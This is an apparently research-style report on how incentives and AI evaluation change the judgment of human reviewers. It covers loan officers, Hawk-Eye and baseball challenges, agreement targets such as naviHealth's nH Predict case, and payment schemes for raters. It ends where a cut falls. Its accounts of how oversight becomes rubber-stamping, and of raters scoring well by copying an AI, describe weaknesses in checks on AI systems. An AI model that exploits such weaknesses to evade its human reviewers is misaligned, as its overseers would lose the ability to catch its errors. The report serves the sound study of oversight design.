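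According to that draft, incentives "distort judgment and beliefs". The later version is more cautious and offers three explanations. Officers paid for approvals might look less carefully and so notice fewer warning signs. They might worry about how it would look to approve a loan they had rated poorly. Or they might engage in wishful thinking, because it is uncomfortable to believe that the loans they want to approve are bad.

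Officers paid for every approval didn't open significantly fewer sections of each file, which is some evidence against the first explanation, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful drop. The experiment can't distinguish between the other two. If officers were protecting their reputations, the pay affected only what they wrote down, whereas wishful thinking would mean it affected what they believed, which is closer to internalization.

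Whatever the explanation, the bonus produced riskier loans and better ratings at the same time, so a manager who relied on the ratings might have thought the loans were safer.

Loan officers also made better decisions when their pay rewarded accuracy. Officers who faced a penalty for defaults were 11 percentage points less likely to approve bad loans than under the baseline, and each loan they approved earned the lender about $150 to $175 more. When they had to spend their own allowance to open sections of a file, they opened about one more section than under the baseline.

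That extra effort disappeared when the researchers delayed paying the same rewards by three months. This could be a problem for AI oversight, where an error may take months to come to light. Planted errors would help, because the employer can reward overseers as soon as they catch one.

### Where scoring beat human judgment

Human judgment was often poor before lenders adopted credit scores, so the evidence so far doesn't necessarily mean that lenders should rely less on scores. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) studied a company that financed used cars for people with low incomes or bad credit. Before 2001, staff at its dealerships asked applicants about their income, work and family, and didn't formally record much of what they learned. Every buyer had to pay at least $600 up front.

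In June 2001 the company began scoring applicants using their credit histories. It raised the minimum down payment to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants and let the safest borrow more for better cars. Profits rose by roughly $1,000 per loan, on an average loan of about $9,000. In the first year, about 50% of the borrowers rated safest repaid in full, compared with 31% of those rated riskiest.

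This compares one year with another, so other changes could explain part of the gain. The economy slowed in between, and 12% fewer people applied. But every dealership became more profitable, and adjusting for local unemployment and house prices slightly increased the estimate. Any soft information the dealerships lost was worth less to the company than the hard information it gained.

The published paper, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, reports that scoring also narrowed the gap in profits between dealerships, which suggests that scoring may have made up for poor judgment at some of them.

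A randomized experiment provides stronger evidence. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) reports on a car lender that randomly assigned 140,000 applications to people or to an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and were 6.8% less likely to default. The published version reports that people did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones.

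Loan officers were least useful in complicated cases, where supporters of human oversight often expect people to be most useful. The gap between the officers and the algorithm was also larger where the officers' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's, so some of it may reflect bad incentives rather than bad judgment. The experiment didn't test whether a person checking the algorithm's decisions would have improved them.

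Scoring can also be fairer than human judgment. In a review of earlier research, Khoei (2026) credits automated lending with reducing bias and expanding access to credit. Loan officers can be biased because of how their employer measures them. In a model from *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021), loan officers rewarded for a short-term outcome turn away applicants who are short of cash, even when lending to them would be profitable in the long run. But a more accurate score doesn't help everyone. After the car finance company began scoring, fewer of its high-risk applicants bought a car.

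Khoei also proposes that many lenders still employ human underwriters despite automation because people protect them during events that weren't in the model's training data, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. People can do this only if they know something the model doesn't. The subprime lenders had much less of this protection once they stopped using soft information.

### Lost information, lost incentive or lost ability?

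A loan officer may approve a bad loan because they lack information, have no reason to use what they have, or can no longer interpret it, and the default rate alone doesn't show which.

The evidence is strongest for lost incentive. In the Indian experiment, the same officers' judgment got better or worse from one session to the next as their pay changed, too quickly for them to have lost and regained an ability. The officer with the €4,000 loan had the higher debt figure and typed over it.

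Evidence from China supports the same conclusion. In *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015) studied a bank during reforms in 2002 and 2003, when many Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more authority over lending. Afterward, the bank's internal risk ratings predicted loan outcomes better. The officers either already had the skill to assess loans or learned it quickly once their judgment mattered. The reforms followed China's entry into the World Trade Organization, so other changes in the economy may have contributed to the improvement.

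There is also good evidence of lost information, but in the subprime market this was because lenders no longer bore the losses and so neglected soft information. Better incentives would encourage officers to ask new applicants more questions, but they couldn't recover information nobody had collected on existing loans. At the European bank, officers had nowhere to enter soft information, so they had little reason to ask for it. Berg and colleagues didn't measure whether they stopped asking.

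None of these studies shows that scoring made loan officers less able to judge a borrower. The car lender's human underwriters did badly on complex loans, but they may never have been good at them. To test for lost ability, a bank could give officers old applications with known outcomes, hide the scores and pay them for accuracy. All the officers would have the same information and reward, so if those who had spent years with automated decisions did worse than equally experienced colleagues who had decided for themselves, lack of practice would be a likely reason.

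## Do people work and decide differently when an AI evaluates them?

When their pay changed, the loan officers in India judged applicants differently. Other experiments keep the task and reward the same but tell some participants that an AI will evaluate them and others that a person will. Most participants were online workers, real applicants, or people asked to imagine they were applying. The closest evidence on people whose job is to judge comes from sport, where camera systems check umpires' calls and can overturn them in front of a crowd.

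### How people present themselves to an AI

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, report 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached an unspecified task. Those who expected an AI assessor gave themselves an average of 6.00 out of 7 for approaching it analytically, for example by figuring things out logically, compared with 5.59 among those who expected a human assessor. The difference is 0.44 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 67th percentile. People who expected an AI also said they would rely less on intuition (4.20 versus 4.82).

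The effect was smaller when something was at stake. In another study, 1,789 people applied for places in a research pool by ranking four analytical and four intuitive qualities according to how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical qualities could add up to anything from 10, if all four came first, to 26, if all four came last. The median total was 16 among people who expected an algorithm to judge them and 18 among people who expected a person. Freelancers who applied for a real event-planning job also described themselves as slightly more analytical to an AI, but the researchers couldn't guarantee that they had assigned the freelancers at random.

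Nobody had told the participants what the AI valued, so they responded to their own guess that it puts analytical qualities first. They rated their belief that the assessor prioritizes these qualities at 5.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. In models of strategic classification, by contrast, people usually respond to a rule they can see or have learned something about.

To test whether the belief caused the effect, Goergen and colleagues asked some people facing an algorithm to write down why it might also be able to focus on emotion and intuition. Their median total was 21, compared with 19 for others facing an algorithm and 20 for people facing a human. Changing the belief therefore more than canceled the effect, although the instruction also gave people a hint about what the algorithm might reward.

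People can adapt their behavior even when no AI is evaluating them. Researchers surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had just completed a company's game-based assessment. According to the Rotterdam School of Management (2025), the company's software doesn't use AI, but most applicants suspected an algorithm, and those with stronger suspicions reported adapting more. The correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion explained little of the difference in how much applicants reported adapting.

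Some employers tell applicants that an AI will screen them but a person will make the final decision. This assurance reduced the effect but did not remove it. In the same ranking task, the median total was 18 with an AI assessor, 19 with an AI followed by a person, and 20 with a person alone. The recruiter who makes the final decision therefore still reads applications that applicants have tailored to the AI.

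The tailoring could change who gets the job. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted only applicants who rated their analytical approach above 6 out of 7, 27% of the people in their data would have passed with an AI assessor but failed with a human one. An employer with this rule would partly be selecting people for their beliefs about AI.

### Writing for an AI grader

Those studies mostly measured how people described themselves, but the captioning experiment by Almog and colleagues measured the work people produced. They asked 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs of daily life and paid $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image. About half the participants knew that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and the rest knew that a graduate student would. Both groups were graded on the same criteria, which were that captions should be interesting,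 effortful and accurate. Afterward, both kinds of grader scored every caption.

| Average per caption | Written for a person | Written for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Time in seconds | 94 | 85 |
| Share with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's grade (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Human graders' grade (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who wrote for ChatGPT produced more text in less time and pasted text about twice as often, which suggests that more of them used outside help, such as a language model.

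ChatGPT gave the captions written for it lower grades, but human graders gave them slightly higher ones, by 0.10 points. An employer who only wanted captions that people liked would therefore have had no reason to prefer the other captions. By the human grades, the captions written for ChatGPT were worse only after accounting for length. An extra 100 characters raised a caption's grade by about 1 point from the human graders and 0.5 points from ChatGPT, so the 22 extra characters in these captions should have added about 0.22 points to the human grade. For captions of the same length, those written for ChatGPT were about 0.12 points worse according to the human graders and 0.38 points worse according to ChatGPT.

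Participants may have misjudged their graders here too. Almog and colleagues suggest that people wrote less for human graders because they expected humans to prefer concise captions, but the human graders rewarded length more than ChatGPT did.

Employers have a strong financial reason to use AI graders despite such effects. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67 and took a day of programming, while grading them with graduate students cost $6,480.

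Writers also have less reason to hide a model's help from an AI reader. Almog and colleagues cite research by Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott in which human evaluators penalized cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT. But Goel and colleagues found that language models that grade written answers favor answers from models similar to themselves. If they grade people's work the same way, people can raise their scores by having a similar model write for them.

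If an AI grades the written explanations that overseers have to give for their decisions, an overseer could score well by having a model write them. The explanations would then no longer be evidence that anyone had examined the case.

### Tennis umpires under automated review

In 2006, professional tennis tournaments began letting players challenge umpires' calls. The umpires call a ball in or out without seeing any machine's result. If a player challenges the call, a camera system called Hawk-Eye shows on a large screen where the ball landed, and that result replaces the umpires' call. Hawk-Eye's average error is 3.6 mm.

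Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) could measure umpires' errors both with and without review. Its November 2026 revision compares 109 matches without review to 589 with it. The table shows errors per 100 calls on balls that landed within 100 mm of the line.

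| | Without review | With review, before correction | With review, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, umpires called it in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Ball was in, umpires called it out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

Hawk-Eye review reduced errors by about a third overall, mostly by correcting umpires' calls. The umpires' own calls may also have improved a little. After adjusting for differences between the matches, the researchers estimate that umpires made 1.1 fewer errors per 100 calls, but this difference could be due to chance. They found no evidence that umpires became careless because they expected the machine to catch their mistakes.

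The type of error changed more clearly, particularly on the closest calls, where umpires became more likely to call balls in. The share of balls landing up to 20 mm out that they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, while the share landing up to 20 mm in that they wrongly called out fell by an estimated 4.1 points. On the closest serves, which are much faster than other shots, the overall error rate rose by 7.3 points, from about 32%. Umpires' initial calls therefore got worse on some of the hardest cases, even though their average accuracy did not fall.

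The evidence for the shift is good but not conclusive. The data include only seven tournaments without review. In a comparison of the same tournaments with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant.

### How fear of being overruled shifts a threshold

Umpires can change their calls in this way without seeing the ball any differently. Suppose an umpire thinks there is a probability p that the ball landed in. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, the umpire should call it in when:

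p > C_in / (C_in + C_out)

C_in is how much the umpire minds wrongly calling a ball in, and C_out is how much they mind wrongly calling one out. If they mind both equally, the threshold for calling a ball in is 50%. If they mind a wrong "out" call twice as much, it falls to 33%. They will then call a ball in when they think there is a 40% chance that it was, and they will be wrong on 60% of such balls, compared with 40% if they had called them out.

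Tennis umpires have a reason to mind wrong "out" calls more than wrong "in" calls. When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the point is usually settled. But an "out" call stops the rally, so if Hawk-Eye overturns it, the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which the players may also dispute.

The correction rates support this explanation. Players challenge only some mistakes, so Hawk-Eye corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls. If umpires had disliked every reversal equally, review would have pushed them toward calling balls out. Fear of reversal could have pushed them toward calling balls in only if they minded the reversal of an "out" call at least 1.6 times as much as the reversal of an "in" call, assuming that they otherwise minded the two mistakes equally.

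Umpires also reacted to reversals during a match. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a later close ball in than after it upheld an "out" call. After it overturned an "in" call, they shifted toward "out" by an estimated 6.7 points, but this result is less certain.

Fear of embarrassment is one possible cause, and another is that umpires learned from Hawk-Eye that they had been calling too many balls out. The share of balls within 20 mm of the line that they called in rose from 43% before review to 49% after it. The researchers can't separate learning from embarrassment or from the wish to avoid a dispute. A leading official from the time told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

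Something similar could happen to people who oversee AI systems. Suppose customers can appeal rejected insurance claims, but nobody appeals when a reviewer pays a fraudulent one. A reviewer who dislikes being overruled would then approve more doubtful claims. Their total error rate might barely change, so the employer would need to track wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals separately.

The balance between error types can also determine whether review is worthwhile. In tennis, if the two mistakes do equal harm and correcting them has no downside, the changes in umpires' calls make review about a third more valuable than if umpires had kept calling as before. If a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, the changes reduce the value of review.

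### Baseball umpires and the machine's strike zone

In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate judges whether the pitch passed through a zone above the plate (a strike) or missed it (a ball). In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge these calls. The league spent seven years testing an automated system, and its surveys found that players, managers and fans strongly preferred challenges over full automation (*Inside Baseball*, 2026).

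The corrections are very public. At a game in Cincinnati, the crowd roared as the system overturned two consecutive third-strike calls by the umpire C.B. Bucknor (Front Office Sports, 2026). Players challenged six of his other calls in that game, and the system reversed four.

*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4.1 million calls by baseball umpires from 2015 to 2026. It measures where each edge of the umpires' strike zone lay and how sharply calls changed from strike to ball there. The edge gets sharper when an umpire becomes better at telling strikes from balls, and the zone gets smaller when an umpire becomes less willing to call strikes.

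In 2026, the umpires' zone moved toward the machine's by more than earlier trends predicted, but its edges were only about as sharp as those trends predicted. Near the edge of the zone, umpires miscalled 27.1% of four-seam fastballs between 2015 and 2025, and 19.9% in 2026. Almost all the improvement came from calling fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone, where the error rate fell from 41.9% to 25.0%. The error rate on pitches inside the zone stayed at about 15%. For changeups, a slower pitch, the error rate inside the zone rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

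Umpires also showed less favoritism under the challenge system. Before 2026, they had tended to call a smaller zone, which helps the batter, for batters selected several times for the annual All-Star game, but that advantage narrowed. Another bias remained, with umpires still calling the largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the smallest when the batter had two strikes and no balls.

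Challenges may not be the whole explanation, because the league introduced a new definition of the strike zone at the same time. Umpires may have moved their zone to follow the new definition, whether or not they feared being overruled. Their accuracy had also been rising for years before challenges began, reaching a record 92.83% in 2025, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*. Cameras had monitored umpires long before then, and Lee and colleagues cite a 2019 study by John Charles Bradbury that found some evidence that an early system, QuesTec, had reduced shirking.

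Agreeing more with the machine counts as improvement here because the league now uses the machine to define a strike. *Automated Balls and Strikes* explains that Umpire Scorecards, a site that publishes umpires' accuracy, adopted the machine's zone as its standard for the same reason. The site warned that this change might lower measured accuracy by a percentage point or two, even if umpires made the same calls.

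An AI system that people oversee can be wrong, so changing their decisions to match it is an improvement only where it is right. If the league had set the machine's strike zone two inches too low, umpires who wanted to avoid reversals would have had the same reason to follow it, and they would have copied its mistakes.

The umpires made each call before seeing the machine's, a protection that many overseers lack. They could adapt to the machine's general tendencies but couldn't copy its call on a particular pitch.

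Challenges also gave umpires incomplete feedback. Even when an umpire's call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged it only about 19 to 30% of the time, and pitchers and catchers 31 to 65%. An umpire who learned only from challenges would get a skewed picture of their own errors, which could push them toward whichever call was less likely to be challenged. According to Almog and colleagues, a 2026 working paper by Constantine Michopoulos and others found that umpires' thresholds can shift within a game when one side puts more pressure on them through challenges.

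### How long the effects last

The self-presentation effect seems to reverse quickly when the assessor changes. In one study, Goergen and colleagues asked 1,138 people to describe their approach to tasks twice, at least four days apart. People who switched from an AI assessor to a human one described themselves as less analytical the second time, while those who switched the other way described themselves as more analytical. Across both orders, people rated how analytical they were at an average of 6.00 out of 7 with an AI assessor and 5.52 with a human, and the order made no significant difference.

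This suggests that people had changed their answers to suit the assessor and hadn't adopted its supposed standard as their own. In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), de Bellis goes further, saying, "We become what we believe AI wants to see." The study supports a weaker claim, that people describe themselves that way while they think an AI is judging them. Its participants also only imagined one brief assessment, which is very different from years of daily scoring. None of them moved from an AI assessor to no assessor, which would have tested internalization more directly.

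The captioning experiment lasted about 75 minutes, and Almog and colleagues leave its long-term effects as an open question.

After the machine changed a ball to a strike, baseball umpires called a slightly larger strike zone at the corrected edge for the rest of the game. Lee and colleagues could not detect this change at the start of the umpire's next game, but they couldn't rule out a small lasting effect. Umpires' broader shift toward the machine's zone may last longer than their reaction to a single correction, because calls can be challenged in every game.

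In tennis, the shift grew with time. The share of close balls that umpires called "in" rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month once calls were subject to review, after falling at a similar rate before. A reaction to the system's novelty would probably have faded instead.

None of these studies followed people after AI stopped evaluating them. In the closest evidence, *Essays on Human Capital* (Cho, 2024) examined baseball umpires in leagues that introduced automated help with calls and later withdrew it. After the withdrawal, umpires' accuracy fell about two percentage points below its original level, and after a full season of help, it had not quite recovered by the end of the next season. Because the system helped umpires make calls rather than grading them, the decline is better evidence of deskilling than of adaptation to a metric.

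A baseball league could test the effect of review directly by suspending challenges in randomly chosen games while its cameras kept recording every pitch. If umpires kept to the machine's strike zone in those games, that would be evidence that they had adopted its standard or learned from it. If they returned to their old zone, the threat of reversal had probably changed their calls without changing their judgment.

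## What happens when reviewers are scored on agreement with the system they review?

Many people who review AI systems see the system's verdict before deciding whether to override it, whereas umpires in tennis and baseball make their calls before they see the machine's. Some employers also score reviewers on how closely they agree with the system. This scoring pressures reviewers to conform, because agreeing becomes safer than disagreeing, whatever they believe.

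Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability q that the system's verdict is wrong. If they override a correct verdict, they take the blame, which costs them B. If they approve a wrong one, they can point to the system, so the blame costs them a smaller amount, A. A target for agreement adds a penalty T for every override, right or wrong. Approving then costs the reviewer q·A on average, and overriding costs (1 − q)·B + T, so overriding is worthwhile only when:

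q > (B + T) / (A + B)

The table shows how sure the reviewer has to be. The last column assumes the reviewer's estimates are accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| Situation | A | B | T | Overrides when at least this sure | Machine errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no target | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 75% |
| System provides cover | 4 | 10 | 0 | 71% | 49% |
| Cover and a mild target | 4 | 10 | 2 | 86% | 27% |
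| Cover and a strict target | 4 | 10 | 4 | Never | 0% |

The reviewer's knowledge is the same in every row. Once the penalty for disagreeing is as large as the blame for approving a mistake, they lose nothing by approving verdicts they are certain are wrong. A reviewer who cares about the people affected has a higher A, because approving a mistake also troubles their conscience, so it takes a larger penalty to stop them from objecting.

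### The nH Predict case

The best-known example of such a target comes from naviHealth, which manages nursing-home and rehabilitation coverage for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth Group bought the company in 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with records of six million others and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

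Ross and Herman's (2023) series for the health news outlet STAT drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Case managers, many of them nurses or therapists, ran the algorithm, gathered medical records and decided whether to press for a longer stay. If they recommended ending coverage, one of the company's physicians made the final decision.

According to the documents, case managers' goal for 2022 was to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. The company tightened this to less than 1% for 2023. It calculated the figure across all of a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay a total of 101 days.

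The 1% target leaves case managers little room to disagree with the algorithm. One case manager had 27 patients, and the algorithm had given one of them 17 days. If it had given all of them 17 days, the total would have been 459 days, and 1% of that is less than five days. One patient who needed an extra week would then have put the case manager over the target unless others went home early.

Former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the length-of-stay target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including that target, and for filing documents late. She and two other former case managers said the physicians refused most of their requests for longer stays. A case manager who asked for an extension therefore risked their own score for a small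 chance of helping the patient.

Case managers had a training document on how to respond if a nursing home said a patient wasn't safe to leave. They were to point out that the algorithm had compared the patient with similar people, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A naviHealth spokesperson said the aim was to get nursing homes to supply evidence for a longer stay.

The company told STAT that it neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so. It said physicians made adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. Its spokesperson acknowledged the 1% target but described it as one of several measures based on company-wide data. The spokesperson said that a miss prompted supervisors to look into the reasons, and that they didn't apply the target to an individual patient's care or judge employees on it alone.

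The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence that managers punished people for missing it is weaker because it comes mainly from a few former employees. The target didn't stop every extension. One internal presentation shows that case managers met it early in 2023 but exceeded it by the summer.

The former case managers described a choice between their job and their conscience, and they still thought the patients needed care. This fits conformity pressure better than internalization. But people who had come to accept the algorithm's standard would have had less reason to talk to reporters, so these interviews can't show how common internalization was.

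Patients' families sued on November 14, 2023, the day STAT reported the target. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company limited employees' discretion through the 1% target and disciplined or fired those who deviated from the algorithm. The complaint cites STAT for both claims, so it isn't independent evidence of either.

The complaint also alleges that the algorithm has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). Patients are more likely to challenge denials that look wrong, so the share of all denials that were wrong is probably lower.

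UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 2026) says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, its name for these frontline staff, can approve care but can't deny it. It says only naviHealth's roughly 122 physicians can deny care, after reviewing the patient's clinical information. This doesn't rule out STAT's account, because a target that discourages coordinators from approving longer stays would send more cases to the physicians, even if the physicians made every denial.

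The courts have not settled the dispute. A judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026, the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to hand over records of how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and physicians since November 2017. The order did not decide whether the company uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

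The same order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise began before 2022, the first year for which STAT documented a target, and the company changed more than one thing at once, so we can't tell from the rise what effect the targets had. The personnel records might show that effect if they allow a comparison of similar patients before and after the company tightened the target.

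On September 4, 2026, UnitedHealth Group denied the whole paragraph about the target and discipline in one sentence of its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), without saying which parts it disputed. The court had not yet certified the case as a class action. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) had given the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to request certification and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. Those dates may move, since the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told both sides on September 1 to propose further extensions (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

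### When only disagreement needs a reason

Even without setting a target, an employer can discourage overrides by asking reviewers to explain only their disagreements with the system. In the payoff formula, T includes the time and exposure that an explanation involves.

Polish job centers began using an algorithm in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Counselors had to justify changing a profile but not accepting it. According to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, counselors changed 0.58% of profiles. They also had little time, feared their supervisors' reaction and often thought the system was objective, so the requirement to justify changes may have had little to do with the low rate.

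Judges in Kentucky responded very differently to a similar rule. A 2011 law made release without money bail the default for defendants whom a risk assessment rated low or moderate risk, and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that 90% of defendants would have been released without money bail at the first decision if judges had followed the default. The actual figure was 29%, so judges departed from the default in at least two-thirds of the cases it covered.

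The formula suggests why. In Kentucky, T was small because a few words were enough to justify a departure, and A was large because a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger. In Poland, A was small because a counselor who accepted the wrong profile was unlikely to hear about it again.

The Kentucky recommendations still had some effect. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Alex Albright compared cases in which judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by about 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes the increase to the recommendations shielding judges from blame if a released defendant reoffended.

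One argument for making overrides harder is that many of them are mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges in a large American city. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better. Making every override harder would prevent many of the first group's mistakes, but it would also discourage the judges who do better than the algorithm.

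### Scoring the people who rate AI output

Companies that hire people to label data or compare chatbot answers often can check the work only by measuring agreement. They may compare a rater's answers with other raters', or mix in test questions whose answers they have already set. On CrowdFlower, an early labeling marketplace, software removed workers from a job when their accuracy on hidden test questions fell too low.

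Some developers select raters for agreement before the work begins, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues, describes screening applicants partly on whether they flagged the same sensitive texts as the researchers and ranked answers in a similar order. The researchers aimed for about 75% agreement on each. Even so, the raters they hired agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

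Agreement checks catch careless work, and a company that pays by the task needs some way to do that. But they can also remove people who disagree for good reasons. Suppose raters judge 100 chatbot answers, 80 clear-cut and 20 contested. A careful rater with a minority view matches the consensus on 76 of the clear answers and five of the contested ones, and scores 81%. Someone who tosses a coin scores about 50%. Someone who is equally careful on the clear answers but guesses the majority view on the contested ones might score 95%.

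A 75% cut-off removes only the coin-tosser, but an 85% cut-off also removes the honest dissenter. The remaining raters then agree more, which makes the data look more reliable. The company could avoid losing the dissenter by checking raters only on clear-cut answers, where the dissenter scores 95% and the coin-tosser still scores 50%.

Minority judgments can reflect real differences between raters rather than random noise. Nitesh Goyal and colleagues found in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) that raters' identities affected how toxic they considered comments about identity groups. A strict agreement check could therefore remove much of one group's view from the data. Raters who know about the check also have a reason to suppress that view themselves, and if they do, the company will never see the disagreement.

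Agreement checks also miss raters who all copy from the same source. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33 to 46% of crowd workers on a small summarizing task had used a language model. Raters who consult the same model will tend to agree with one another, so an agreement check may reward them for using it.

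CrowdFlower's test questions were a simple automated way to score raters against pre-set answers, and a company could use a language model's answers instead. Little public evidence shows how often companies score raters this way. Varsha Bansal reported in *Wired* in 2025 that a Google contractor appeared to be using its raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. If a company then scored its raters against such a system, it would penalize them for correcting the system's mistakes. In the earlier insurance example, the most accurate reviewer agreed with the software on only 93% of claims, so a 95% cut-off would remove that reviewer and keep anyone who copied the software.

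### Paying for honest answers without an answer key

Economists and computer scientists have designed payment schemes that reward honest reports even when nobody knows the right answer. Simply paying raters to agree doesn't do this. If 70% of raters prefer one answer and 30% the other, a rater in the minority who lies more than doubles their chance of matching a randomly chosen colleague.

In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Dražen Prelec proposed asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of raters find a chatbot's reply offensive, but the average prediction was 20%. The raters who answered "offensive" earn a bonus, and the 70% who answered "inoffensive" don't. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion think it is more common than other people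 do. If so, each person expects to score best by answering honestly, as long as everyone else does too. The method also needs many respondents and an extra question for each item.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a simpler scheme in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). It pays two raters for agreeing on the same item and subtracts a payment if their answers to different items match. Raters who call everything acceptable gain nothing, because they agree just as often on different items as on the same one.

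The scheme assumes that raters have only their own judgment to go on, which isn't true when they can see an AI's verdict. Suppose half of all posts are hateful, raters are right 80% of the time, and an AI is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, and that each is as likely to label a hateful post harmless as the reverse. The table shows what happens when both raters follow the same strategy.

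| Strategy | Agreement on the same post | Agreement minus agreement on different posts | Accuracy on posts the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 68% | 18 points | 80% |
| Call everything acceptable | 100% | 0 points | 50% |
| Copy the AI | 100% | 50 points | 0% |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme fixes the problem in the second row but gives the highest scores for copying the AI. Even if the other rater is honest, a rater who copies the AI averages 24 points instead of 18.

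Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that this problem is more general. When raters can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to observe, schemes that only compare their reports can't rule out that all of them will report that signal and skip the work. Gao and colleagues found that a simpler method, which compares some reports with a trusted evaluator's answer and pays a fixed amount for the rest, gives stronger incentives with fewer trusted checks.

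These schemes can also backfire with real people. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Xi Alice Gao and colleagues had online participants play a repeated game in which such a scheme set their pay. These participants learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, while most of those who received a fixed payment were consistently truthful.

Trusted checks work for overseers only if they include cases the AI gets wrong. In the example, the AI is right more often than the raters on a random sample of posts, so raters would still earn the most by copying it. An employer that wants independent judgment has to give extra weight to the AI's known errors and hide them among cases the AI got right, so that raters can't score well by disagreeing with everything.

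## Does working with AI weaken the skills needed to check it?

Rewards for independent judgment achieve little if overseers can no longer tell when the machine is wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how automation itself could cause this. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Operators who no longer run a plant by hand get worse at it, yet taking over usually requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong.

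Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but AI overseers could face the same problems. One is that people lose skills. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but after a long period of only monitoring, they may perform like novices, overshooting the setting and having to correct it.

Newer operators may never acquire the skill, because people learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack.

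People can also stop paying attention even when they still have the skills to check the work. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

People need practice if they have lost a skill and teaching if they never learned it. An expert who has stopped paying attention would gain little from either, and might need an alarm or a shorter shift instead.

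### Colonoscopy with and without AI

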